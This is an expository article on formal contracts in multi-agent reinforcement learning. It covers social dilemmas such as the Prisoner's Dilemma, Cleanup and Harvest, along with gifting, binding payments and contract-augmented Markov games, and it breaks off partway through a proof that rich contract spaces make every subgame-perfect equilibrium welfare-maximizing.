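# Formal Contracts Between Reinforcement Learners: Contract-Augmented Markov Games and Their Welfare Guarantees

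## Social dilemmas that unfold over time

A contract-augmented Markov game is a model from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error from its own numerical reward. Before play begins, one agent may propose a contract, a binding rule that transfers reward between the agents depending on what happens in the game. If the others accept, the environment makes the transfers automatically, so the agents don't have to trust each other to make them.

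Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced the scheme in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), which became a conference paper in 2023. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues published the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in 2024. Its central claim is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium (a demanding kind of stable play, defined below) maximizes the agents' total reward if the agents can see the full state of the game and the set of available contracts is rich enough.

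That would be a strong result, because selfish learners often do much worse. The usual reason is a social dilemma, in which each agent does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest example has two agents who each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. In the version that Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell use, the rewards are as follows, with the row agent's reward first:

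| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| Row defects | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent earns 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent earns -2 by defecting and -3 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so the row agent doesn't need to guess what the column agent will do. The column agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn -2 each, when they could have earned -1 each by cooperating.

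Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from -1 to 0 by defecting. A promise beforehand doesn't change this, since the agent who made it still gains 1 by breaking it. Each defection also lowers the other agent's payoff by 2, twice what the defector gains, so both could benefit from a deal if they had some way to bind themselves to it.

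### Markov games

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses once. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, objected that real dilemmas rarely have this form. A fishing crew, for example, overfishes through thousands of small decisions, most of them harmless on their own, while watching what the other boats do. Leibo and colleagues concluded that cooperation is a property of whole patterns of behavior and comes in degrees, so to study it they needed a model in which agents interact over time.

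The standard one is the Markov game, which consists of:

- a set of states $S$, each a full description of the situation at one moment (where every agent stands, which apples are on the ground);
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents together;
- for each agent, a reward function $r_i(s, a)$, which depends on the state $s$ and on the joint action $a$, so that one agent's move can change another's reward;
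- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, Leibo and colleagues' default, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

An agent's policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and learning means adjusting the policy. Write $\pi$ for the policies of all the agents together. The value of $\pi$ to agent $i$, starting from state $s$, is the discounted reward that the agent can expect:

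$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Welfare is the sum of these values over all agents, taken from the starting state:

$$W(\pi) = \sum_i V_i^{\pi}(s_0)$$

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state and a single step. Its welfare is -2 if both players cooperate, -3 if only one does and -4 if neither does.

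Welfare in this sense, and therefore the guarantee for contracts, concerns only the agents' total reward, regardless of how it is divided. A game in which one agent collects 100 and four collect nothing has the same welfare as one in which all five collect 20. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, thought that no single number could describe a group with mixed motives and reported a measure of equality alongside the total.

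In many experiments, the agents also see only part of the state. In those of Hughes and colleagues, each agent saw a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself, and its policy mapped that view to an action. The central theorem on contracts, however, assumes that agents see the full state.

### From two agents to many

To decide when a Markov game counts as a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues reduced it to a table like the one above. They picked one set of policies to count as cooperative and another to count as defecting, let pairs of these policies play the game through, and entered the long-run rewards in the four cells. Call the results $R$ (both cooperate), $P$ (both defect), $S$ (the agent cooperates and the other defects) and $T$ (the reverse). The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state, these inequalities hold:

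- $R > P$ and $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and it beats being the only cooperator;
- $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited;
- $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both: defecting pays against a cooperator, or it protects against a defector.

The Prisoner's Dilemma above meets all of these conditions, with $R=-1$, $P=-2$, $S=-3$ and $T=0$. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same conditions and checks them separately for each agent, so that the agents can have unequal stakes. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely, for any Markov game in which agents who each pursue their own reward get less in total than they could have. This looser sense is enough for the theory of contracts, which doesn't need a list of cooperative policies.

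Leibo and colleagues built two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that, after two hits, removes the other from play for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and much less where they were plentiful. Wolfpack rewarded joint hunting. Both games reduced to the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the same experimental change could encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other, so the table leaves out information that matters for learning.

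A table of four cells can't describe five agents, so Hughes and colleagues replaced it with two curves, which show what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other agents who cooperate. Their conditions for a dilemma follow those of Leibo and colleagues, except that nothing corresponds to $2R > T + S$. They also singled out intertemporal dilemmas, in which defecting is the best choice over any short enough horizon and the damage comes later. They studied two such games, a new one called Cleanup and Harvest, which builds on an apple-gathering game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). In that paper, Perolat and colleagues had adapted a design from 2010 to learning agents. The experiments on contracts use simplified versions of both Cleanup and Harvest.

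### Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup, five agents move around a grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Eating an apple earns 1. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and at high levels they stop growing. Hughes and colleagues add waste with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the river. They start each episode with slightly more waste than the level at which growth stops, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing, and agents have to leave the orchard to do it because their cleaning beam has a short range.

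This is a public goods problem: one agent does the work and everyone shares the benefit. As long as someone else is cleaning the river, an agent does better by harvesting in the orchard, and this is not hard to learn. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which includes a game of this type, an agent that keeps written notes wrote "Let them clean while I harvest" and recorded that it had earned 10 apples in one trial and 15 in the next by harvesting while others cleaned.

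In Harvest, which has no river, each apple again gives a reward of 1, but apples grow back only near other apples. Hughes and colleagues set the chance of regrowth per step at 0.05 for a spot with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none, so a bare patch stays bare until the episode ends. A new apple takes about 20 steps on average to appear at a spot in a dense patch and about 200 at a spot with one neighbour, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

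Here agents are tempted to take too much from a common stock. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a widely used suite of test games, illustrates this with the last apple in a patch. An agent alone on the map has no reason to eat it, except near the end of the episode, because the patch will yield more if it survives. When rivals are present, one of them will probably eat the apple if the agent leaves it.

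Both games have different versions, which matters when comparing results. The Melting Pot version of Harvest has lower regrowth rates (0.025, 0.005 and 0.001). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Cleanup that subtracts 1 from an agent's reward each time it uses the cleaning beam, whereas in the original, cleaning only takes time away from eating.

Hughes and colleagues checked that their games are dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or free-ride and measuring what everyone earned. Ordinary selfish learners then failed to reach good outcomes in either game. Harvest-type games have shown a similar pattern when agents can temporarily remove each other with a beam. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes how the agents explore, then overharvest until returns collapse, and finally learn to remove one another, which lets the apples recover because fewer agents are left to eat them.

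Agents in Cleanup can do well as a group by taking different roles. When Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with a built-in dislike of earning more than others, the successful groups had two agents who steadily cleaned the river while the rest could eat. This division of labour can produce a lot of reward, but a selfish agent has no reason to clean unless something makes it worthwhile.

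### Empty threats

Nash equilibrium carries over directly to Markov games, where it means that no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy. When play unfolds over time, though, this definition allows some strange equilibria. Suppose two agents, A and B, face a dirty river in a simplified, turn-based version of Cleanup. B decides first whether to clean. If B doesn't, A decides. If either cleans, ten apples grow. The cleaner arrives late and gets three, while the other agent gets seven. If neither cleans, no apples grow.

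Suppose A's strategy is never to clean, whatever B does. B's best reply is to clean, since three apples are better than none. A then gets seven apples and can't do better, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It depends on A's threat that if B doesn't clean, A won't either, and both will starve. But if B went to the orchard without cleaning, A would have to choose between cleaning for three apples and not cleaning for none, and A would clean. The threat is therefore empty, and it is consistent with Nash equilibrium only because B cleans and A never has to carry it out.

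A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out. It is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone at any state, including states that play never reaches. Only one equilibrium in the example is subgame-perfect. In it, B leaves the river alone, A cleans, and the apples split seven to three in B's favour. This requirement matters for contracts because an agent who receives an offer must work out what would happen if it refused. If empty threats counted, a proposer could get almost any terms accepted by threatening ruin.

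A subgame-perfect equilibrium can still have a bad outcome. Suppose the two agents repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, with a state that records whether anyone has ever defected. Defecting in every round is subgame-perfect. If the agents are patient enough, so is cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Under this second strategy, cooperating forever is worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting now earns 0, followed by -2 in every later round, which is worth $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation therefore holds if $\gamma \geq 1/2$. The game then has both a good equilibrium and a bad one, and subgame perfection doesn't determine which one learning agents reach. This is why it matters that the claim about contracts covers every equilibrium. Showing only that some equilibrium is efficient would be a far weaker result, since this game already has one without a contract.

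Punishment can also change what agents do. In Hughes and colleagues' versions of Cleanup and Harvest, an agent can fire a fining beam that takes 50 reward from its target and 1 from the user, so each hit reduces welfare by 51. They found that agents averse to earning less than others use these fines to protect the apples in Harvest, but that the fines cancel out much of the group's gain.

A payment between agents leaves their total reward unchanged, so agents harmed by another's behaviour can pay it to change and still come out ahead, provided the behaviour harms them more than it benefits the other agent. In economics, this idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that a farmer will pay a neighbouring cattle-raiser to keep fewer steers whenever the crops saved are worth more than the meat lost. He also argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the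 two will reach the most productive arrangement regardless of which one the law initially favours.

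## Adding a contract stage to a game

Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser can make a bargain because each can hold the other to it. Agents in a Markov game can't hold each other to an agreement unless the environment's designer gives them a way to. The designer could let agents give each other reward as they play, commit to particular actions, or, as formal contracts do, commit to payments that depend on what happens.

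The Escape Room game from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the differences. In the two-agent version, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 if it pulls the lever or walks to a closed door. If one agent pulls the lever and the other leaves, they earn 9 in total. But a selfish agent won't pull the lever, because it would lose 1 and get nothing back, so both stay where they are and earn 0. When Yang and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning to train each agent to maximize its own reward, none of the agents earned a positive reward.

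### Gifts

Gifting lets an agent hand some of its own reward to another during play, with no commitment beforehand. Wang and colleagues analysed the zero-sum form, in which the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021). They proved that in a one-shot game, where everyone chooses at the same moment, gifting leaves the set of pure-strategy Nash equilibria as it was. (In a pure strategy, an agent picks one action for certain.)

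The proof is short. Let each agent $i$ choose an ordinary action $a_i$ and also a gift $g_{ij} \geq 0$ to every other agent $j$. Its payoff is then

$$u_i(a, g) = r_i(a) - \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij} + \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ji}$$

Agent $i$'s gifts appear only in the middle term, where they reduce its payoff. They can't influence what the others do, because all agents choose at the same time. Any strategy with a positive gift is therefore strictly dominated by the same action without the gift, so nobody gives anything in equilibrium. When all gifts are zero, the payoffs are those of the original game, so the actions must also be an equilibrium of that game. Conversely, every equilibrium of the original game remains one when gifts become possible, since no agent gains by changing its action and adding a gift only lowers its payoff. The same holds for mixed strategies, because no equilibrium strategy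 gives any probability to a strictly dominated choice.

Gifting fails in the Escape Room whichever order the agents move in. Suppose agent 1 is willing to give agent 2 a gift of 2 for pulling the lever, which would leave them with 8 and 1. If agent 1 gives first, agent 2 does best to keep the 2 and stay where it is. If agent 1 waits until it has left and received its 10, it does best to give nothing, and agent 2, expecting this, doesn't pull. Both would be better off if agent 1 could commit to giving the 2 if and only if agent 2 pulls the lever, but it has no way to do that.

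Repetition can make gifting work, as it can make cooperation work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the two agents play the version with the late gift in round after round, and agent 2 pulls the lever as long as agent 1 has paid for every earlier pull. If agent 1 withholds the payment, it gains 2 now but gives up 8 in every later round, so it pays if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) \geq 2$, or $\gamma \geq 0.2$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated play can add equilibria. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* cites their proposition as a reason to look beyond gifting but omits this qualification, although Cleanup and Harvest both run over many steps. The case against gifting in such games is therefore weaker than the proposition suggests. But gifting doesn't remove the bad equilibria, since never pulling and never paying remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the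 repeated Escape Room. The good equilibrium also disappears if both agents know which round is the last, because agent 1 won't pay in that round, so agent 2 won't pull, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn.

Wang and colleagues used gifts differently, to guide learning agents towards a better equilibrium in games that already have several. Agents in these games often settle on a poor one.

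Gifting is also hard to learn. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the reward that follows within the same episode. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates to the recipient's policy, which usually take many episodes. The giver may therefore register only a loss of reward during the episode in which it gives.

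### Binding actions

If the problem is that agents can't keep promises, the obvious remedy is to let them bind themselves to actions. They would agree on a joint policy before play, and the environment would enforce it. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents would agree to cooperate because each would then get -1 instead of -2.

In the Escape Room, however, an agreement under which agent 2 pulls the lever and agent 1 leaves would give agent 2 -1, and agent 2 can have 0 by refusing. It refuses, even though the agreement would raise total reward from 0 to 9. In general, write $\pi^0$ for the policies that the agents would follow without an agreement and $\pi^*$ for the ones they would be bound to. Self-interested agents sign only if

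$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s_0) \geq V_i^{\pi^0}(s_0) \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

An agent may refuse a contract that raises total welfare, because one agent's large gain can outweigh another's loss. In Cleanup, an agent bound to spend the whole episode at the river would eat no apples, so it would have no reason to sign.

Agents that are alike can get around this. The two agents in the Escape Room could bind themselves to a coin toss over who pulls the lever, which gives each an average payoff of 4.5, and agents in Cleanup could agree to take turns at the river. But taking turns wastes time when agents have to walk between the river and the orchard, and neither agreement helps if only one agent can reach the lever. In that case, the agent that pulls the lever has to get something in return from the one that leaves.

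### Binding payments

A formal contract commits the agents to payments that depend on what they do. In the Escape Room, the agents could agree that agent 1 pays agent 2 2 units if agent 2 pulls the lever. If agent 2 pulls it, agent 2 nets 1 and agent 1 keeps 8. If agent 2 stays still, it gets 0. Both agents would sign because each would get 0 without the contract. Any payment strictly between 1 and 10 would work, and its size determines how they share the gain of 9.

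The payment solves both earlier problems. Agent 1 can't withhold it once the door is open, whereas it could withhold a gift. The payment also leaves agent 2 better off for doing the costly job, which an agreement about actions alone would not.

Researchers had combined binding agreements with side payments before. *Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) uses the "coco value" (short for cooperative/competitive), a rule that assigns each player a payoff in two-player games where such agreements are possible. The paper extends the rule to games played over time and shows that agents can learn the values with a provably convergent variant of Q-learning, a standard method of estimating how much each action is worth. The rule sets how the gain is divided, so neither player makes an offer that the other could turn down.

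The incentives that Yang and colleagues study are closer to gifts. Each agent learns a function that uses its own observations and the other agents' actions to set a reward for each of them. During training, the recipients update their policies under the current incentives and play again. The giver then changes its function in the direction that would have raised its own reward from the environment in this second round. This avoids the difficulty with an ordinary giving action, because the giver takes the recipients' learning into account. Yang and colleagues prove that two agents using a simplified version of the method converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

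These incentives differ from a contract in three ways. Recipients can't refuse them. The giver can change its incentive function after every update, so it is committed only until the next one. And the payments needn't balance, because the giver's cost is a penalty, weighted by the experimenter, that counts when its incentive function is trained but not when its policy is. The giver also needs to know the recipients' policies and how they learn, or to model both, in order to compute how the incentives affect them. Under a contract, a responder only needs to judge whether the offer leaves it better off.

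### What a contract is

Haupt and colleagues describe contracts as "binding transfers of reward, under pre-specified conditions". To make this precise, take a Markov game with $n$ agents and write $A$ for the set of their joint actions. A formal contract consists of two parts. The main one is a function

$$\theta: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}^n \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i(s, a) = 0 \;\text{ for every } s \text{ and } a$$

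Agent $i$ receives $\theta_i(s,a)$ when the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$, and a negative value means the agent pays. The other part is a signing transfer $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, whose entries also sum to zero. The agents pay or receive it once, when they accept the contract, and it doesn't depend on anything they do later.

The function $\theta$ changes which actions are worth taking. The signing transfer is made before the agents act, so it can't change which actions are worth taking then, but it can shift reward from agents who gain a lot from the contract to agents who would otherwise refuse it.

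The transfers must sum to zero, so the agents can't create reward by signing a contract. Without this condition, every agent would accept a contract that gave everyone 100 reward, and the welfare figures would be meaningless. The condition also assumes that reward is in common units, so that 1 taken from one agent is worth 1 to another.

This definition is very broad. A contract can give reward to an agent for taking a single action in one particular state, or take reward from an agent for eating the last apple in a patch. It can also pool all rewards and divide them equally. With two agents, this contract is $\theta_1(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_2(s,a) - r_1(s,a)\right)$ and $\theta_2(s,a) = -\theta_1(s,a)$.

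The same breadth makes a fully general contract very long. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) criticizes both contracts and learned incentives on this point, because if payments depend on individual actions, an agent has to specify a payment for every joint action in every state. With five agents and eight actions each, there are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ joint actions. Each needs four numbers (the fifth follows because the payments sum to zero), so the contract needs 131,072 numbers per state. In practice, the designer fixes a contract space $\Theta$, the set of contracts the proposer may choose from, which may be limited to contracts of one simple form, such as a fine whose size the proposer picks.

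### The augmented game

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell build the negotiation into the game rather than treating it as a separate step beforehand. The result is again a Markov game, so any algorithm that can train agents on Markov games can in principle train them to negotiate as well, and subgame-perfect equilibrium applies to offers and answers in the same way as to moves.

The augmented game has four kinds of state. For each kind, the following table gives the agents' actions, agent $i$'s reward and the next state.

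| State | What the agents do | Reward to agent $i$ | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal (the new starting state) | The proposer picks a contract | 0 | Acceptance, with that contract on offer |
| Acceptance, one for each possible contract | Each responder accepts or refuses | $b_i$ if all accept, otherwise 0 | Play under the contract if all accept, otherwise play without one |
| Play under contract $\theta$, written $(s, \theta)$ | Everyone chooses an ordinary action | $r_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a)$ | $(s', \theta)$, with $s'$ drawn as in the original game |
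| Play without a contract, written $s$ | Everyone chooses an ordinary action | $r_i(s,a)$ | $s'$, drawn as in the original game |

The proposer therefore needs new actions for naming any contract in $\Theta$, and the responders need new actions for accepting or refusing it. Formally, an agent in a Markov game has the same actions in every state, so these new actions also exist during ordinary play but have no effect there. Ordinary actions, such as moving left, likewise have no effect while a contract is on offer.

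A signed contract stays in force until the episode ends. The state includes $\theta$ at each step, and the agents can't renegotiate. If a proposal is refused, the proposer can't make another in the same episode. In this basic version one agent proposes, but other versions have several proposers.

All responders have to accept the contract. If any of them refuses, the game goes ahead without one. This protects each agent from payments it hasn't consented to, but it can also lead to a stalemate. If two responders answer at the same time and both plan to refuse, neither gains by accepting alone, because the contract needs both. Refusal by both is therefore an equilibrium even if the contract would benefit them. The problem goes away if they answer in turn and hear each other's answers. If everyone before has accepted, the last responder decides whether the contract takes effect, and accepts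 if it gains from it. The responder before it can foresee this and accepts as well.

Each agent now has more to decide. A responder's policy must specify a response to every possible contract and an action for every combination of state and contract. If the proposer can choose any fine between 0 and 2, even the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a single state, becomes a game with infinitely many states. Subgame perfection requires equilibrium play in all of them, including under contracts nobody signs, because agents can judge an offer only if they know how everyone would behave under it.

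To decide, a responder compares the offer with its rejection value, which is what it expects to earn if the contract fails and the original game follows. Write $V_i(s_0, \theta)$ for its expected reward from play under the contract, with transfers included, and $V_i(s_0)$ for its rejection value. If discounting starts with the first ordinary move, it gains from accepting when

$$b_i + V_i(s_0, \theta) > V_i(s_0)$$

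If this holds for every agent, including the proposer, we can add up the inequalities. The signing transfers and the transfers under $\theta$ cancel, so the agents' total reward from the environment must be higher under the contract than without it. A contract that benefits every agent therefore has to raise welfare, and it can do so only by changing how the agents play. The main theorem gives a much stronger result, that welfare reaches the highest possible level.

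The proposer might prefer to leave the game alone. It can, provided $\Theta$ includes the null contract, under which nobody ever pays anything.

### One episode, step by step

Take a small version of Cleanup with three agents. Agent 1 proposes the following contract: every time agent 2 cleans a square of the river, agents 1 and 3 each pay it 0.2. Agent 3 starts far from the apples and expects to eat few of them, so agent 1 adds a signing transfer of 1 from itself to agent 3. The episode could then begin like this:

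| Step | What happens | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 proposes the contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Agents 2 and 3 accept | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Agent 2 cleans a square while the others walk to the orchard | -0.2 | 0.4 | -0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | Agent 2 cleans another square, and agent 1 eats an apple | 0.8 | 0.4 | -0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | Agent 2 leaves the river, and agents 1 and 3 each eat an apple | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

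The totals equal the number of apples eaten, as they would if the agents behaved the same way without a contract. At step 4, agent 3 pays for cleaning although it has eaten nothing yet. It accepted this at step 2 because it expected the signing transfer and later apples to make up for it. If agent 3 had refused, agents 1 and 2 couldn't have kept the contract between themselves. Ordinary Cleanup would have started at step 3, and agent 2 would have had to decide whether to clean without payment.

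Agents under a contract can still take any action that the original game allows, and the contract changes only their rewards. Agent 2 can therefore stop cleaning at step 5, as it does in this example. According to Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, the model has "no concept of breaking" a contract, because the environment changes the rewards itself and agents cannot withhold a payment. Two firms might call it a breach when a cleaner stops work, but the model treats this as another action with its own transfer, which is zero here.

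In his thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, Christoffersen (2024) treats contracting as software infrastructure that lets agents commit in advance to changes in their incentives. This is easy to provide in a simulation, since the program that computes the rewards can add $\theta_i(s,a)$ to them. To calculate this term, the program needs access to the state and every agent's actions.

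### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the whole scheme at work in a few numbers. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell use a contract under which any agent that defects pays 1.5 to the other. If both defect, both pay, and the two fines cancel. The payoffs under the contract are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | -1, -1 | -1.5, -1.5 |
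| Row defects | -1.5, -1.5 | -2, -2 |

When only the column agent defects, for instance, its payoff falls from 0 to -1.5, and the row agent's rises from -3 to -1.5. The total in each cell is the same as before. The row agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the column agent does. It gets -1 rather than -1.5 if the column agent cooperates, and -1.5 rather than -2 if the column agent defects. The same holds for the column agent, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

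Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, even though its payoffs haven't changed. They are the same because each agent pays a fine of 1.5 and receives 1.5 from the other. If one agent switches to cooperating, it still receives the other's fine but avoids its own, gaining 1.5 and losing only the 1 it would have gained by defecting.

With a fine of 1.5, these are also the payoffs that the agents would have if they pooled their rewards and split them equally, since the average of -3 and 0 is -1.5. Other fines work too. For a fine of size $f$, a cooperator earns -1 against another cooperator and $-3+f$ against a defector, while a defector earns $-f$ against a cooperator and -2 against another defector. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

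$$-1 - (-f) = f - 1 \quad \text{against a cooperator}, \qquad (-3 + f) - (-2) = f - 1 \quad \text{against a defector}$$

So cooperation is dominant if the fine is above 1, and defection is still dominant if it is below 1. At exactly 1, an agent's own choice doesn't affect its payoff, so every combination of actions is an equilibrium.

The threshold is 1 because an agent gains 1 by defecting. The fine doesn't have to cover the harm to the other agent, which is 2. If one agent defects, the cooperating agent is worse off than under mutual cooperation when $f = 1.5$ and better off when $f = 5$. This difference doesn't affect the equilibrium outcome, since both agents cooperate and nobody pays the fine.

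Backward induction gives the outcome of the negotiation. Without a contract, both agents defect and each earns -2, which is therefore each agent's rejection value. Under a fine above 1, they cooperate and each earns -1. The responder accepts such a contract because it gains 1. The proposer also prefers -1 to -2, and a fine below 1 would leave it at -2, so it proposes a fine above 1 if the contract space includes one.

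A signing transfer would let the proposer ask for more. If the responder has to pay 0.6 on signing, it gets -1.6, which is still better than -2, and the proposer gets -0.4. Both agents still cooperate, because the signing payment doesn't depend on what they do afterwards.

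## Why every equilibrium is efficient when contracts are rich enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a proposer that cares only about its own reward still picks a contract under which both agents cooperate. Theorem 3.1 of *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* extends this result to every Markov game in which all agents see the full state. Write $R_{\max}$ for the bound on the reward that an agent can get in a single step. The theorem has two parts:

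1. If the contract space contains every contract with transfers of at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game maximizes welfare.
2. If deviations from a welfare-maximizing policy are also detectable, then it's enough for transfers to depend on the current state and the next one. A contract then needs one entry for each of the $|S|^2$ pairs of states.

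One selfish agent writes the contract, and the others can refuse it. If that agent can write any contract, the group will earn as much in total as it would if a single controller chose everyone's actions to maximize total reward.

The bound $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ equals $R_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, the discounted total an agent would get by earning the maximum reward at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and apples worth 1 each, the bound is 100. The contract space must therefore include fines as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game. This is a worst-case figure, and much smaller fines often work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any fine above 1 is enough.

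Deviations are detectable if the next state shows whether any agent departed from the chosen policy, and which one. Suppose the policy in Cleanup requires agent 2 to walk to the river. If it walks to the orchard instead, its new position shows that it deviated, so a contract can fine it without any record of the agents' actions. But if agents 2 and 3 both stand next to the same patch of waste and the waste disappears, the next state may not show which of them removed it.

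This means the program that makes the transfers needs to observe less, but it doesn't necessarily make the contract shorter. A grid world usually has far more states than joint actions, so $|S|^2$ is larger than the number of state and joint-action combinations, although most pairs of states never occur consecutively.

### The most the proposer can earn

The proof starts with a limit on the proposer's reward. Let agent 1 be the proposer and agents 2 to $n$ the responders. As before, $V_i(s_0)$ is agent $i$'s rejection value. Let $W^*$ be the highest welfare any joint policy can reach from the starting state.

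Transfers cancel in the total, so the agents together get at most $W^*$. Responders who accept take at least their rejection values out of this sum. The proposer can therefore get at most

$$W^* - \sum_{i=2}^{n} V_i(s_0)$$

This limit also holds if a responder refuses. The agents then play the original game, where their rewards total at most $W^*$ and each responder gets its rejection value.

The proposer can't lower the rejection values by changing its offer. After a refusal, the state doesn't record the offer, so policies that depend only on the state lead to the same play whichever contract the responders refused.

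In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $W^*$ is -2 and the responder's rejection value is also -2, so the proposer can get at most 0. With the signing transfer of 0.6 in the earlier example, it got -0.4. The proposer could ask for a transfer of up to 1, but the responder would refuse anything higher.

### A contract that reaches the limit

Next, the proof constructs a contract that gives the proposer this maximum. It starts from a joint policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes welfare. Finding such a policy is a problem for a single controller who picks all the agents' actions. With finitely many states and actions, such a problem always has a deterministic solution. This solution prescribes one action for each agent in every state, so a contract that depends on actions can immediately identify any agent who deviates.

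A forcing contract fines every such departure. One way to write it is to charge an agent $F$ each time it departs from $\pi^*$ and divide the money equally among the others:

$$\theta_i(s,a) = -F \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq \pi^*_i(s)] + \frac{F}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[a_j \neq \pi^*_j(s)]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every fine an agent pays goes to the other agents, so the transfers sum to zero.

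Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and that everyone else follows $\pi^*$. An agent that departs from $\pi^*$ once and then returns to it can gain at most $R_{\max}$ in the current step, and at most $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ later from having moved the game to a better state for itself. The total is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a fine $F$ of this size cancels even the largest possible gain. If no single departure raises an agent's return at any state, then no series of departures does either, by a standard result for discounted games. Following $\pi^*$ is therefore subgame-perfect under the contract. When rewards can be negative, the same argument works if $R_{\max}$ stands for the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward.

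Because the theorem covers every equilibrium, the proposer must also be sure that the agents won't settle into a worse one after signing. The fines themselves create a possible problem here. An agent might depart from $\pi^*$ today if this would lead others to depart later and pay fines to it. A high enough fine rules this out. By always following $\pi^*$, an agent never pays a fine, so it can secure at least 0 from any point on. The agents' total from any point on is at most $nR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and since none of them can end up below 0, none can expect more than this total. A departure can therefore gain an agent at most

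$$R_{\max} + \gamma \, \frac{n R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

If $F$ is larger than this, every agent follows $\pi^*$ in every equilibrium under the contract. This rough argument requires a fine up to $n$ times as large as the theorem's bound, but nobody pays the fine in equilibrium, so making it larger doesn't reduce the agents' rewards.

With the fines in place, the agents will follow $\pi^*$ once they have signed. Some responders may earn less under $\pi^*$ than under a refusal, however, and they won't sign for nothing. The signing transfer takes care of this. Responder $i$ receives

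$$b_i = V_i(s_0) - V_i^{\pi^*}(s_0)$$

This is the difference between its rejection value and what it earns under $\pi^*$. If the difference is positive, the proposer pays the responder, and if it is negative, the responder pays the proposer. (The proof in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* describes the transfer as a payment from the responders, but its sums agree with the formula here.) Each responder ends up with exactly $V_i(s_0)$, and the proposer gets

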